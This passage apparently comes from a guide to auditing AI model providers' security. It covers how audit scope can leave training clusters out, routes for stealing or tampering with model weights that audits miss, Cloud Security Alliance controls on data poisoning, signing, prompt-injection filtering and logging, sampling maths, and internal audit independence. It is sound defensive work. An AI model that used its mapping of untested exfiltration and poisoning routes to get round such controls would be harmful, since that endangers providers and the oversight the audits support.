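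The inclusive method gives the reader more information, but the supplier must describe its controls, sign a statement about them and let another company's accountant examine them. A cloud company with thousands of customers has little reason to do so when it can send all of them the same report. A small firm that leases a cluster to one or two AI companies may well agree, especially if it has no report of its own. The model provider should ask before it signs the lease, while it still has some bargaining power.

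ISO audits don't offer this choice. The certification body examines how the company selects and supervises its suppliers, but the certificate doesn't cover the suppliers' own operations.

### How a control falls between two audits

Suppose a model provider rents a cluster for three months. During training, the machines save checkpoints to their local disks. At the end of the lease, someone has to erase those disks.

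The AI provider's audit report excludes the cloud host's controls, on the assumption that the host erases the model checkpoints. The host's report describes how it destroys broken disks but makes customers responsible for deleting data from working machines. Such duties are called complementary user entity controls, meaning things that a supplier's customers must do for the supplier's own controls to be enough. Each accountant tests only the controls covered by their own report and finds no exceptions, although the checkpoints are still on the disks when the next customer starts using the machines.

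Reading each report separately won't reveal this problem. The provider's auditor, or a careful buyer, has to compare them in both directions:

1. Take every control that the provider expects of the host, and find the test and its result in the host's report.
2. Take every control that the host expects of its customers, and find the test and its result in the provider's report.
3. Check that the host's report covers the same service, the same sites and the same months.

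The third comparison matters because a host's report may cover its ordinary cloud servers but leave out a newly opened cluster of AI chips. The host may also carve out one of its own suppliers, such as the data centre's landlord. The evidence about locks and guards is then in a separate report, which someone needs to obtain.

### An example with eight environments

A fictional model provider trains its own models, sells access to them and lets a partner, a large cloud company, host them. Its customers receive a SOC 2 report on "the API and enterprise product", which covers three of the provider's eight environments.

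| Environment | What it holds | In the report? | Route that remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned training cluster | Checkpoints and newly trained weights | No | An engineer copies a checkpoint before it reaches the weights store |
| Rented training cluster | The same, on a host's machines | No | An intruder uses the provider's account, or someone finds files left on the disks |
| Research sandbox | Copies of weights for experiments | No | A researcher downloads a copy |
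| Data store | Training data, but no weights | No | Someone plants harmful examples that alter the next model |
| Weights store | Finished weights | Yes | None within the store |
| Backup | Copies of the finished weights | Yes | None within the backup |
| Own inference service | Weights loaded to answer requests | Yes | None within the service |
| Partner-hosted inference service | A copy on the partner's machines | No | Someone takes the copy in transit or from the partner |

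Seven of the eight environments hold model weights, and the report covers three of those seven. Someone could steal a model from any of the other four without touching anything the accountant tested. An attacker could also alter a model through the data store, which the report doesn't cover either.

The product description sounds reasonable, and the whole report can be accurate. The accountant may even examine the weights store thoroughly. She asks for every account that can read it and finds the inference service, the backup program, the transfer to the partner and the research sandbox. A manager has approved all four, so the control passes. But 60 researchers might share the sandbox, and the audit doesn't cover what they do with the weights afterwards.

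Some controls also cannot be tested properly within this boundary, because it includes only the production systems. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance lists a check under IAM-09 that no individual has access to both raw training data and production models. An auditor needs the access lists for both the data store and the production systems to carry out this check.

The company can close most of these gaps without auditing all eight environments in full. It can add the owned cluster and the data store, which nobody else's audit will cover. It can add its own part of the rented cluster, since the accounts, keys and training jobs there belong to the company even though the machines do not. It can give researchers a way to run models without receiving the files, which would justify leaving the sandbox out. For the partner, it can obtain a report on the hosting service and compare the two.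 The new scope statement might read:

> This audit covers the training, storage and serving of the company's language models from 1 January to 31 December. It includes the company's own training cluster, its accounts and workloads on the rented cluster, the data store, the weights store, the backup and the company's inference service. It also includes the research, infrastructure and security teams that use these systems. It excludes the research sandbox, which holds no full weights and cannot connect to the weights store. It also excludes the host's physical security and the partner's inference service. The company reviews both suppliers' SOC 2 reports for these.

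An auditor can check each of these sentences, and every route in the table now has an owner. How to test the controls inside each environment is a separate question.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish

As of late 2026, none of these four companies publicly states whether its security audits cover its model-training or research systems. Their published descriptions of audit scope mostly list products.

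OpenAI comes closest to mentioning training, though in a certificate about governance. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers its consumer and business "products and models", in its roles as AI producer and provider. In ISO's vocabulary, a producer designs and develops AI systems, so the management system should cover how OpenAI builds models. But this doesn't show that an auditor checked who can copy checkpoints from a training cluster.

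OpenAI's security audits cover products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products, six of which are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701: the API, the coding assistant Codex and four versions of ChatGPT. The table doesn't include training or research systems, though the full system description may well be more specific. The current SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers with an account can request it.

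The published descriptions also differ in places. On its portal, OpenAI says the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, but the table adds Codex and the ChatGPT versions for healthcare and teachers. Buyers of those three should ask for the current certificate. OpenAI also says the STAR registry has evaluated its products, although the entry is only a Level 1 self-assessment.

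Anthropic publishes less about scope. In a help article on its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, it lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and both types of SOC 2 report but doesn't describe what each one covers. The best public clue is the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which describes Claude for Enterprise and the API as running in a "production environment" that has undergone a SOC 2 Type 2 assessment. This suggests that the assessment covers the systems that serve customers, but it doesn't establish whether training is also covered.

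The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes an ISO/IEC 42001 entry that explains the standard in general terms but doesn't state the certificate's scope. When Anthropic announced the certificate, it directed readers to its Trust Center for a copy, and a buyer should read the scope there.

Google Cloud (2026) has the longest list, with well over a hundred services covered by Google's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, its SOC reports or both. These include the Gemini app and Generative AI on Vertex AI, which gives business customers access to models. The list doesn't mention Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, or the systems used to train Gemini. It does include Compute Engine and other services that customers can use to train their own models. A company that trains on Google's cloud can therefore point to more published audit coverage of its infrastructure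 than Google offers for its own training.

At Google, too, audit coverage depends on which service a customer uses. AI Studio, a tool for developers, gives access to Gemini models but is not on the list. In *Is Google AI Studio ISO 27001/SOC2 certified?*, an undated question on Google's developer forum, a reply to wdym confirmed that AI Studio had no ISO/IEC 27001 certification and recommended Vertex AI. Google's models may thus be available both inside and outside an audited service. For ISO/IEC 42001, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* gives the scope as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, again without mentioning training.

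Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for ISO/IEC 27001 covers Azure, Dynamics 365 and other Microsoft online services, "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". It refers to a 2024 Statement of Applicability, so buyers should ask for the latest version. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* also refers to the development, deployment and operation of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. However, neither document mentions training systems, and developing an online service isn't necessarily the same as training a model.

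A second ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, through which Microsoft offers models including OpenAI's. Microsoft's Level 2 entry in STAR for AI covers only Microsoft 365, although the headline *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025) refers to the whole company.

With Microsoft's Copilot, the security of model training can fall outside the audits of both Microsoft and its model suppliers. By its second certification audit in 2026, Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-5 by default and offered Anthropic's Claude as an option, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Microsoft reviews the security and privacy of such suppliers before it adds their models. But its certificate for Copilot can't show how OpenAI protected GPT-5 during training, and OpenAI's published security scope lists products, not training,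 so a customer who wants to know would have to ask OpenAI.

| Company | Published security scope | Published ISO/IEC 42001 scope | Training and research systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The API, Codex and business versions of ChatGPT | Consumer and business products and models | Not mentioned, although ISO/IEC 42001 covers models |
| Anthropic | Commercial products, including Claude for Work and the API | Commercial products, with no further detail | Not mentioned |
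| Google | A list of cloud and Workspace services, including the Gemini app | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, with their development | Copilot products and Azure AI Foundry Models | Not mentioned, although the scope includes developing the services |

Auditors may have tested part of these systems even where they are not mentioned. If training shares a login system, security team or storage service with the products, auditors will have tested some of the relevant controls, but it would still be a mistake to count training as covered. The quickest way to find out is to ask whether the SOC 2 system description places the training clusters, checkpoint storage and research accounts inside the boundary. The answer can be short, as METR answered the equivalent question about its sandboxes in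 half a sentence.

### Narrow or broad scope

An audit with a narrow initial scope costs less because the company has fewer systems to describe and fewer staff to prepare for interviews, and the auditor has fewer samples to test. The audit can also start sooner if it leaves out research teams, which often change their systems from week to week and may not have kept the approvals and logs that an auditor needs. A Type 2 report requires months of these records.

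A narrow report can also be clearer. Most API customers want to know whether their own data is safe, and a report on the service that handles it lets them find out without reading 20 pages about research clusters. If the budget is fixed, a broad scope may even produce weaker evidence, because the auditor has the same hours to cover more environments and will test less in each.

The main reason for a broad audit scope is to protect the model weights. The newest and most valuable weights are in the training clusters, sometimes months before release, and a product-based boundary excludes those clusters. Customers also benefit from a broad scope, since tampering during training affects every product built on the model.

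The audit boundary should depend on what the company could lose. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes a freely downloadable model can reasonably limit its first audit to its own service and customer data, since anyone can already download most of what a thief would take. A company that trains its own models and keeps the weights secret should include every place that holds a full copy of them, even if some of its products have to wait for a later audit.

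Audit scopes tend to grow, but not necessarily to include training. Help Net Security reported that Microsoft extended its Copilot certification from two AI systems to three by adding Copilot Studio. OpenAI's SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025 covered four products, and at least six were in scope by July 2026. Neither company announced that it had added training. A provider that begins with a narrow audit should therefore set a date for including its training clusters, and a large customer can ask for that date in the contract.

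## Collecting and testing evidence in each environment

After agreeing the scope, the auditor must check whether the controls within it work. The evidence is mainly logs, settings, access lists, approval records and test results. Some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others, so choosing how to test a control matters as much as choosing which controls to test.

### The four audit methods

Auditors can interview staff, observe them at work, inspect records, or repeat the control themselves, which is called re-performance. PCAOB's *AS 2201* ranks the methods in that order, from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The PCAOB regulates the auditors of American public companies and wrote this standard for controls over financial reporting, but the ranking makes sense for model weights too. Suppose a manager has to approve every request to read the weights:

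| Method | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Asks the manager how approvals work | The manager may describe the rule instead of the practice |
| Observation | Watches the manager handle a request | People take more care when an auditor is watching |
| Inspection | Compares approval tickets with the permissions on the system | Staff may have lost tickets or written them afterwards |
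| Re-performance | Checks each permission against the approval rule and compares the result with the manager's decision | It takes longest and needs access to the systems |

Under the PCAOB's standard, an interview alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. This matters for the AICM because some of its checks involve little more than talking and reading. For MDS-04, on baseline requirements for model documentation, the Cloud Security Alliance mostly has auditors review policies and consult the company's leadership. An auditor should also check a few models' documentation against the baseline.

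A good way to start is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one item through the whole process, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At a model provider, the item could be a released model, which the auditor traces from the approval of its training data through the training job, the saved weights and the release decision to the server that runs it. If nobody can say which version of the data the job used, the auditor has found a gap before testing any samples.

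### Good design and working operation

A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people do carry it out that way. The PCAOB treats design and operation as separate tests, and a control can fail either one.

Suppose a manager reviews access to the model weights every quarter. The auditor can see a design problem from the rule alone, since an engineer who leaves the day after a review could keep access for almost three months unless another control removes it sooner. The auditor may then find a problem with operation in the records, such as a missing third review or a manager who approved 180 names in two minutes. In the second case the record looks fine, so the auditor should pick several names and ask the manager why each person needs access. A manager who can't answer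 may not have the knowledge to do the review.

Only a Type 2 SOC 2 report covers how controls operate. If a company replaces a control in July, the auditor of a calendar-year Type 2 report should test the old control for the first half of the year and the new one for the second. A financial auditor who reports on controls as of 31 December can often skip testing the old control.

The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations, which is reasonable for routine approvals. With model weights, however, one unapproved download could be the theft the control was meant to prevent. The auditor should therefore find out what happened in each case before deciding that a deviation is minor.

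### Checking that the list of models is complete

Auditors usually test a sample of models. If they draw the sample from the company's list, they will not find any models the list leaves out. To find those, they have to start from a different source and check the models in it against the list.

Under AIS-04, on secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance sets out how to do this. The auditor obtains an inventory of every model that the company developed or modified during the audit period, taken from the model registry (the company's catalogue of models) and the systems that track experiments. The auditor then compares it with three other sources:

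- Training-job logs can reveal a model that somebody trained but never registered.
- Architecture repositories, which hold the code for each model's structure, can reveal a design that has no matching entry.
- Deployment pipelines, the software that puts models onto servers, can reveal an unregistered model that customers are already using.

Suppose the registry lists 40 models and the logs show 46 completed training jobs that saved weights. The auditor matches 39 of the jobs to registered models. The remaining registered model is a compressed copy of an older one, so it needed no training job. That leaves seven jobs without an entry. Four were failed experiments, and the auditor checks that staff deleted the weights. Two produced special versions for a single customer, and one produced a model that researchers kept for their own use. These last three belong on the list, which now has 43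 models.

The auditor should also check how the company produced the list. A script that selects only models marked "production" will leave out the researchers' model. Under CCC-04, the control on unauthorised changes, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors review the logic of scripts that produce access lists and compare the results with the company's identity system. For some controls, it also suggests checking the inventory against public material, such as release notes and research papers.

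These comparisons can still miss a training run started outside the normal scheduling software. To look for one, the auditor can compare the total chip-hours on the cloud bill with the total in the job logs, and should seek an explanation for any large difference.

### Training

**Data provenance.** Three controls cover where the training data came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. DSP-20 requires the company to document and trace its data sources. DSP-21 requires it to prevent and detect data poisoning. DSP-23 requires it to keep numbered versions of each dataset and prevent unauthorised changes. The auditor asks for the source and licence of each sampled dataset, a record of every filtering step, and the version that each training job used.

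The auditor should test in both directions, tracing some files from the training cluster back to a source and following the data covered by a supplier's contract forward. A typical failure is that someone adds files to a dataset after its approval without changing the version number. The records then show an approved dataset, although the model was trained on different data.

Poisoning is harder to test. The company can put some harmless marked examples into a copy of a dataset to see whether its checks find them. If they do, the auditor knows that the checks work on examples of that kind, but a careful attacker would use examples that look like ordinary data, which the checks may miss.

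**Job logs.** For each training job, the auditor should be able to see who started it, who approved it, which code and data it used, and where it saved the weights. Under IAM-12, which covers unique identities, the auditor looks for records that trace each change to a model to an individual. The records often can't do this because every job runs under one shared service account, which belongs to a program, so even complete logs may show only that "training-service" started all 46 jobs.

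**Notebooks.** Researchers often experiment in notebooks, such as Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that hold code and let users run it piece by piece. Auditors can easily overlook them. AIS-04 requires the company's development policies to cover notebooks, and the auditor checks which roles people have in such tools under IAM-03. The evidence includes a list of notebook servers, their access settings and the results of a scan for saved passwords and keys.

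In a typical failure, a researcher pastes a permanent storage key into a notebook and shares the notebook with the team. Everyone who opens it can then read whatever the key unlocks, and the storage log records each access under the researcher's name. Under IAM-14, the auditor checks that training pipelines use temporary credentials for sensitive data. These limit the damage because a copied key soon stops working.

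MDS-01 covers the security of the whole training pipeline, from data preparation to model training and integration with other systems. It is one of the more demanding Model Security controls, since the Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to review code in depth, examine how staff handle data, assess the infrastructure and conduct interviews. The company should be able to produce a current list of trusted code sources, its role-based access settings and evidence of multi-factor login, all of which the Alliance recommends to model providers.

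The auditor also asks for the settings that block unreviewed code and for a sample of recent changes with the reviewers' names. A common weakness is an exception for automated accounts, which lets any engineer avoid the required review by a second engineer by adding code through a program. To test access directly, the auditor can ask an engineer who isn't allowed to run training jobs to try starting a small one. The attempt should fail and be logged.

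### Storage

**Encryption keys.** CEK-03 requires the company to encrypt sensitive data, including model weights, with software certified to approved standards. The company can easily show that encryption is on, but many cloud stores automatically decrypt a file for any account with the right permissions, so encryption may not stop an employee who has them. A list of the accounts that can use each key is more useful evidence.

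CEK-11 requires a separate purpose for each key, and CEK-12 requires the company to replace keys on a schedule. CEK-21 covers the key inventory, and here the auditor also checks that the company tracks the keys for models separately from its general infrastructure keys. The auditor compares this inventory with the log of key use that LOG-12 requires. In a typical failure, one key protects the weights, the server logs and the backups. A contractor who needs the logs can then use the key that also protects the weights, so only the storage permissions keep the contractor from reading the weights.

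Under MDS-09, the company cryptographically signs its model weights and checkpoints. It uses a private key to produce a signature for each file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. This gives more protection than a checksum alone, because an intruder who can change both the model and the list of checksums can make them match, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

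An auditor can test whether servers verify model signatures by using three copies of a small dummy model: one with a valid signature, one altered after signing, and one signed with the wrong key. The system should load the first and reject the others. At some companies, the release software signs every model but the servers never verify the signatures, or they log a warning when verification fails and load the model anyway. The auditor should also find out who can use the private key, since anyone who can use it can make any file look genuine.

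The MDS-09 specification requires verification whenever a model changes hands or loads from storage, but the checks under it call for verification only before deployment or distribution. An auditor who followed only the checks could miss a training job that resumes from an unverified checkpoint. For the checksums under MDS-08, the auditor can pick several checkpoints, watch an engineer recalculate the values and compare them with the company's baseline.

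**Scanning.** MDS-02 requires scanning model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each stage of the service's life and at every handover. The Cloud Security Alliance advises that each scan record include the model, the time, the scanner's settings, the stage and the result. Companies may scan a model when they download it but forget to scan the converted copy that goes onto the servers. The auditor should therefore choose files from the servers and ask for their scan records.

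**Access records.** The auditor needs four lists to test access to the weights: current permissions, approvals, employees who left during the period, and actual reads of the files. Each comparison answers a different question:

1. Permissions against approvals: does anyone have access without permission from a manager?
2. Permissions against leavers: did the company remove access in time?
3. Reads against permissions: did anyone use an account or route that isn't on the list?

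The controls behind these comparisons include IAM-06 for granting access, IAM-07 for removing it and IAM-08 for reviewing it. A common failure is that a departing engineer loses the company login but keeps a working storage key. Group permissions can also hide who has access. For example, the list may show that "research-infrastructure" can read the weights but not that another group of 60 people belongs to it.

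Under LOG-03, the company monitors for events such as someone copying a model out. The auditor can test this by asking the security team to copy a dummy file the size of a real model to an outside account, then checking whether an alert reaches the right person. This test provides much better evidence than a screenshot of the alert's settings.

BCR-08 requires the company to protect its backups and verify that it can restore from them. The auditor asks for the results of a recent restoration, including checksums and evidence that the restored model still performs as expected. A backup with intact weights is still unusable if it lacks the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. Access controls are also often weaker on backups than on the main weights store. For example, 40 people may be able to read the backups when only 12 can read the store, which lets all 40 copy the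 weights.

### Inference

**API authentication.** AIS-08 requires the company to secure its API. The auditor asks for the login settings of every endpoint (an address that accepts requests) and a list of cancelled access keys. The auditor then sends three requests that should all fail: one without a key, one with a cancelled key, and one that uses customer A's key to reach customer B's model.

If any of these attempts succeeds, the result is important because, as the PCAOB notes, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than that it does. Cancelled keys often still work because some servers keep an old copy of the permissions or an earlier version of the API is still running.

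**Input and output checks.** AIS-09 covers harmful or manipulative inputs, such as prompt injection, and AIS-10 covers unsafe outputs. The company can validate, filter, change or block them. The evidence includes the list of threats the checks address, red-team results and the improvements that followed. The auditor can also send a fixed set of test prompts through every route customers use, because a filter may work on the main API but be missing from the batch service.

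Neither control sets a pass mark. Each provider filters inputs and outputs according to its own policies and the law, so two providers can both pass with very different filters. To compare the providers, a reader needs their policies and test results.

**Logging.** Under LOG-15 and LOG-16, the company logs all inputs and outputs, both their content and details such as the time and the model version. To test this, the auditor can send a request with an unusual phrase through each route and ask staff to find it in the logs. Requests blocked by a filter deserve particular attention because they are the most useful in an investigation and a badly placed logger can miss them.

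These controls can conflict with privacy. The Cloud Security Alliance also has auditors check that input logs leave out sensitive research data and proprietary information unless the company explicitly needs them and protects them properly. A provider that has promised a customer not to keep prompts can't log their content. It should document the exception and log the details it is allowed to keep, such as the account, the time and the model version.

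If a new model causes problems, the company needs to roll back to an earlier version that worked. CCC-09 requires a process for this. The auditor asks for the rollback plan, the conditions that trigger it, the preserved versions and the records of any real rollbacks. Ideally, the auditor also watches and times a drill on test servers.

A rollback plan that covers only the weights will probably fail. The Cloud Security Alliance also lists the serving infrastructure, the API and the tokenizer settings. If a team restores last month's weights but keeps this month's tokenizer, the model may produce nonsense. If the team also restores last month's safety filter, it may reopen a weakness it fixed two weeks ago.

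### The other Model Security controls

The remaining nine Model Security controls apply across environments. The failures in the table are examples of what an auditor might find.

| Control | Evidence to ask for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-03, model documentation | Approved documents for a sample of models, with their version history | A model has customers before anyone approves its documentation |
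| MDS-04, documentation requirements | The required contents, compared with several actual documents | The template has a section on limitations, but staff leave it blank |
| MDS-05, documentation validation | Records of checks after each update, compared with the current model | The document describes the version before last |
| MDS-06, adversarial attack analysis | A ranked list of attacks for each model, with test results | The company reuses one analysis for all its models |
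| MDS-07, model hardening | Defences against each listed attack, tests of them and approval of any loss in performance | Staff add a defence but never repeat the attack |
| MDS-10, continuous monitoring | Performance baselines, alert thresholds and investigations | The thresholds are so wide that no alert ever occurs |
| MDS-11, model failure | An analysis of how the model and its servers could fail, with tests of the backup arrangements | The backup model runs on the same servers as the main one |
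| MDS-12, open model risks | A risk assessment of openly available weights and the advice given to users | The company assesses the models it publishes but not those it downloads |
| MDS-13, secure formats | A list of the file formats in use and the rules for converting between them | An old conversion tool still accepts unsafe files |

Under MDS-07, the company hardens a model against the attacks it identified under MDS-06, so listing fewer attacks makes MDS-07 easier to pass. The auditor should compare the company's list with a public catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, such as MITRE ATLAS, and ask about anything missing.

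The specification for MDS-12 refers to "open models" in general, but most of the checks cover weights that the provider itself has released. Many providers also build on models that others have published. The auditor should include these models, because a hidden flaw in a downloaded model can end up in the provider's own product.

Since the checks under MDS-13 are misplaced, the auditor must work from the control's specification. Some older file formats for model weights, including Python's pickle, can run a program as soon as someone opens the file. Safer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a description of them. The auditor can list the format of every file in the weights store, then ask an engineer to load a harmless test file in a forbidden format, which the system should reject.

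### How many events to test

A large provider may record millions of reads of its model files in a year, too many to examine by hand, so auditors often take a random sample.

Let *p* be the share of events that break the rule and *n* the number of events that the auditor draws. One draw misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one bad event is therefore:

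1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10% of events are bad, 25 random draws have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9^25) of including at least one bad event, but if 1% are bad, the chance is only 22% (1 − 0.99^25).

| Share of bad events | Chance of catching one with 25 draws | With 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 72% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 299 |
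| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

When the share of bad events, *p*, is small, the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is roughly three divided by *p*. If 11% of the events were bad, 25 draws would catch at least one about 95% of the time. A clean sample of 25 is good evidence against failure rates above 11% or so, but only weak evidence against a rate of 2% or 3%.

Sampling is a reasonable way to find sloppy routines, such as managers regularly forgetting to approve access, but a very poor way to find a theft. If one read in a million is the theft, a sample of 25 has a one in 40,000 chance of including it.

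The formula also holds only if the auditor draws at random from a complete list and recognises a bad event when it comes up. If the company chooses the sample, the percentages are meaningless. They also don't apply if the auditor picks one day and reads everything from it, because events on the same day tend to resemble each other.

When the list is short, a sample drawn without repeats is more likely to include a faulty model than the formula suggests. If two of 40 models lack a signature, a sample of 25 different models will include at least one of them 87% of the time, compared with 72% in the table. But with so few models, the auditor might as well check them all.

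Sample size should depend on risk. The PCAOB expects auditors to gather more evidence for riskier controls and to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. A model provider's auditor could test 25 approvals for access to ordinary office software and 300 for access to model weights.

### When to test every event

If a computer can apply the rule, the auditor should usually test every event. For example, a query can compare each read of the weights with the list of accounts that had approval on that date. If 37 out of two million reads have no match, the auditor can investigate each one. A query can also check that every model on a server has a valid signature, or that no key is past its replacement date.

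Such a test can still miss several things:

- **Events outside the log.** Someone who copies a whole disk may leave no record of reading the files on it.
- **Misuse of approved access.** A thief with an approved engineer's login looks the same as the engineer.
- **Bad approvals.** The query can find an approval but can't tell whether the person needed access.
- **Mistakes in the query.** A wrong time zone or a forgotten group of accounts can hide real failures.

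To check the query, the auditor can ask the company to create a known bad event, such as a read of a dummy model by an unapproved account, and see whether the query finds it. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a similar test for monitoring systems under CCC-07, in which auditors introduce artificial faults and wait for the alert. The auditor can then sample the approvals and judge whether they were sensible, which the query can't do.

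An automated control, such as software that rejects every unsigned model, should behave the same way each time, so testing it 300 times adds very little evidence. The auditor can test each possible outcome once, then check who can change the software and whether anyone did so during the audit period.

### Inspecting controls without copying weights or data

An auditor almost never needs a copy of the weights, because nearly every test described here uses only information about the files, such as their names, sizes, permissions, checksums and signatures. If a test does need a model, the auditor can use a small dummy model.

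For live systems, the auditor can write a query, watch an employee run it and take away only the results. A dishonest employee could stage what appears on the screen, so a better option is to give the auditor a temporary read-only account with access to settings and logs but not to the weights. The company should list this account in its inventory of identities under IAM-03, like any other account, and set it to expire when the audit ends.

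Training data is more difficult because the auditor sometimes has to read it, for example to confirm that a filter has removed personal details. The auditor can choose records at random and read them on a company machine that blocks copying and downloads. The company can also replace names in access logs with codes, but each person needs to keep the same code throughout so that the auditor can tell whether one engineer made all the unusual downloads.

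Company policy may forbid an auditor to read customers' logs, as the Cloud Security Alliance recognises under LOG-08, which covers removing sensitive data from logs. In that case, the auditor cites the policy and skips the step, and can use logs from a test environment if there is one. This protects customers, but invented test data may not include the messy prompts that cause the removal software to fail. The audit report should therefore state which logs the auditor examined.

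The evidence also needs protection. The Cloud Security Alliance lists training datasets and inference logs among the evidence that a model provider should document for its audits, and calls for secure storage with access controls. A company that takes this literally could copy its most sensitive data into an audit folder. Recording the data's location, version and checksum is safer and lets another auditor find the same files later. The auditor should also keep the exact query, the time and the number of results.

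An audit file can be valuable to an attacker even if it contains no weights or data, because it may name the people who can read the weights and list every control that failed. Before handing anything over, the company should ask the audit firm where it will keep the file, who can open it and when it will delete it.

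## Keeping internal auditors independent of the teams that build models

An auditor who helped build the training pipeline could run every test described so far and still overlook or excuse its flaws. The A&A-02 specification calls for "independent" audits without defining the word. The Cloud Security Alliance explains in its implementation guidelines for model providers that assessors should be independent of the teams that develop and operate the system.

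Because the rule covers operating as well as developing, it excludes the researchers who write training code, the engineers who run the clusters, and the security staff who manage permissions to the weights. Many companies would otherwise choose the security team for the audit because it knows the controls best.

### Why builders should not audit their own controls

People tend to judge their own work leniently, even when they are honest. Suppose an engineer wrote the script that lists everyone who can read the model's weights and forgot to include service accounts. If he later audits the list, he will probably forget them again, because he will check it against the same mistaken idea of what it should contain.

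Release deadlines add pressure, because if an audit finds that the company can't trace a new model's training data, the release may have to wait and the builders will have to explain why. Schuett (2023) similarly argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often also test it for dangerous capabilities, and since they have strong incentives to release it quickly, they may play down worrying results without realising it.

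Builders also control most of the evidence. They keep the model registry, write the queries and know which logs exist. A builder who audits her own team can leave out a problematic system, and others may not know enough to notice.

Appointing an auditor from another team deals with the leniency and most of the deadline pressure, but an auditor who receives only screenshots chosen by the research team still depends on that team. Auditors therefore need their own read-only access to settings and logs, as well as a separate position in the company.

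The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these links don't prove the auditors caused the improvement.

### What ISO and the Institute of Internal Auditors require

Clause 9.2, on internal audit, is almost the same in ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The company must audit its management system at planned intervals, select auditors and conduct audits to ensure objectivity and impartiality, and report the results to the relevant managers. Neither standard requires a separate audit department or a report to the board. An engineer from the billing team could audit the training cluster and report to the head of research, and a certification auditor could reasonably accept this.

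The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, sets a higher standard. It distinguishes objectivity, which is an auditor's unbiased state of mind, from independence, which depends on the auditor's position. *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, which compares the IIA's earlier and current standards, gives the IIA's definition of independence as freedom from conditions that threaten unbiased work. To have this independence, the head of internal audit needs direct and unrestricted access to senior management and the board.

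The head of internal audit usually reports to the board on the audit plan and findings, and to a senior executive on everyday matters such as expenses. Under the IIA's standards, the board also authorises the head of audit's appointment and removal.

The Chartered IIA, the institute's affiliate in the UK and Ireland, argues that auditors find it hard to stay objective without independence, and that their independence is ineffective if they aren't objective. The billing engineer may be fair-minded, but she isn't independent if the head of research has a say in her next promotion. A head of audit who reports to the board may still go easy on a research lead who is an old friend.

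A company can hold both ISO certificates without following the IIA's standards, so a buyer has to ask the company whether its internal auditors report to the board.

### The three lines model in an AI company

The three lines model divides responsibility for risk between people who take risks, those who monitor them and those who check whether the others are doing their jobs. Schuett notes that most listed companies use it, particularly in finance. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which model providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similar structure. *AI Act Documents* suggests job roles for each part.

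| Part of the company | Posts | What they might do about model weights |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Head of Research, Head of Product | Decide which staff need access, and answer for the risk |
| Second line | Chief Risk Officer, or a vice president for the safety and security framework | Set limits on access, monitor it and challenge exceptions |
| Third line | Chief Audit Executive or Head of Internal Audit | Test the permissions, and test whether the risk officer's monitoring works |
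| Board | Risk committee or audit committee | Hear from the risk officer and the auditor, and hold executives to account |

The Code does not allow the second-line executive to also be responsible for research or product development. Its rules are looser for small companies, where the board itself can periodically assess how the company manages risk.

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The risk officer and the auditor give the board different information. The risk officer might report that only 12 people can read the weights. The auditor might then report that the board shouldn't rely on that figure because it leaves out a group account shared by 60 researchers.

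Real jobs don't always fit the three lines model. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions and oversees the company's safety policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether this job belongs to the first line or the second. If the same person approves a training run and monitors its risks, someone else needs to check the decision.

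At OpenAI, the first two lines may have merged. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that a single executive would take charge of both research and safety. That executive would have to challenge research while being responsible for its progress. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, in the same month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An internal auditor who reports to the board matters more after such a merger, because no one else inside the company may be able to challenge the combined department.

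### Where the AICM falls short of its own rule

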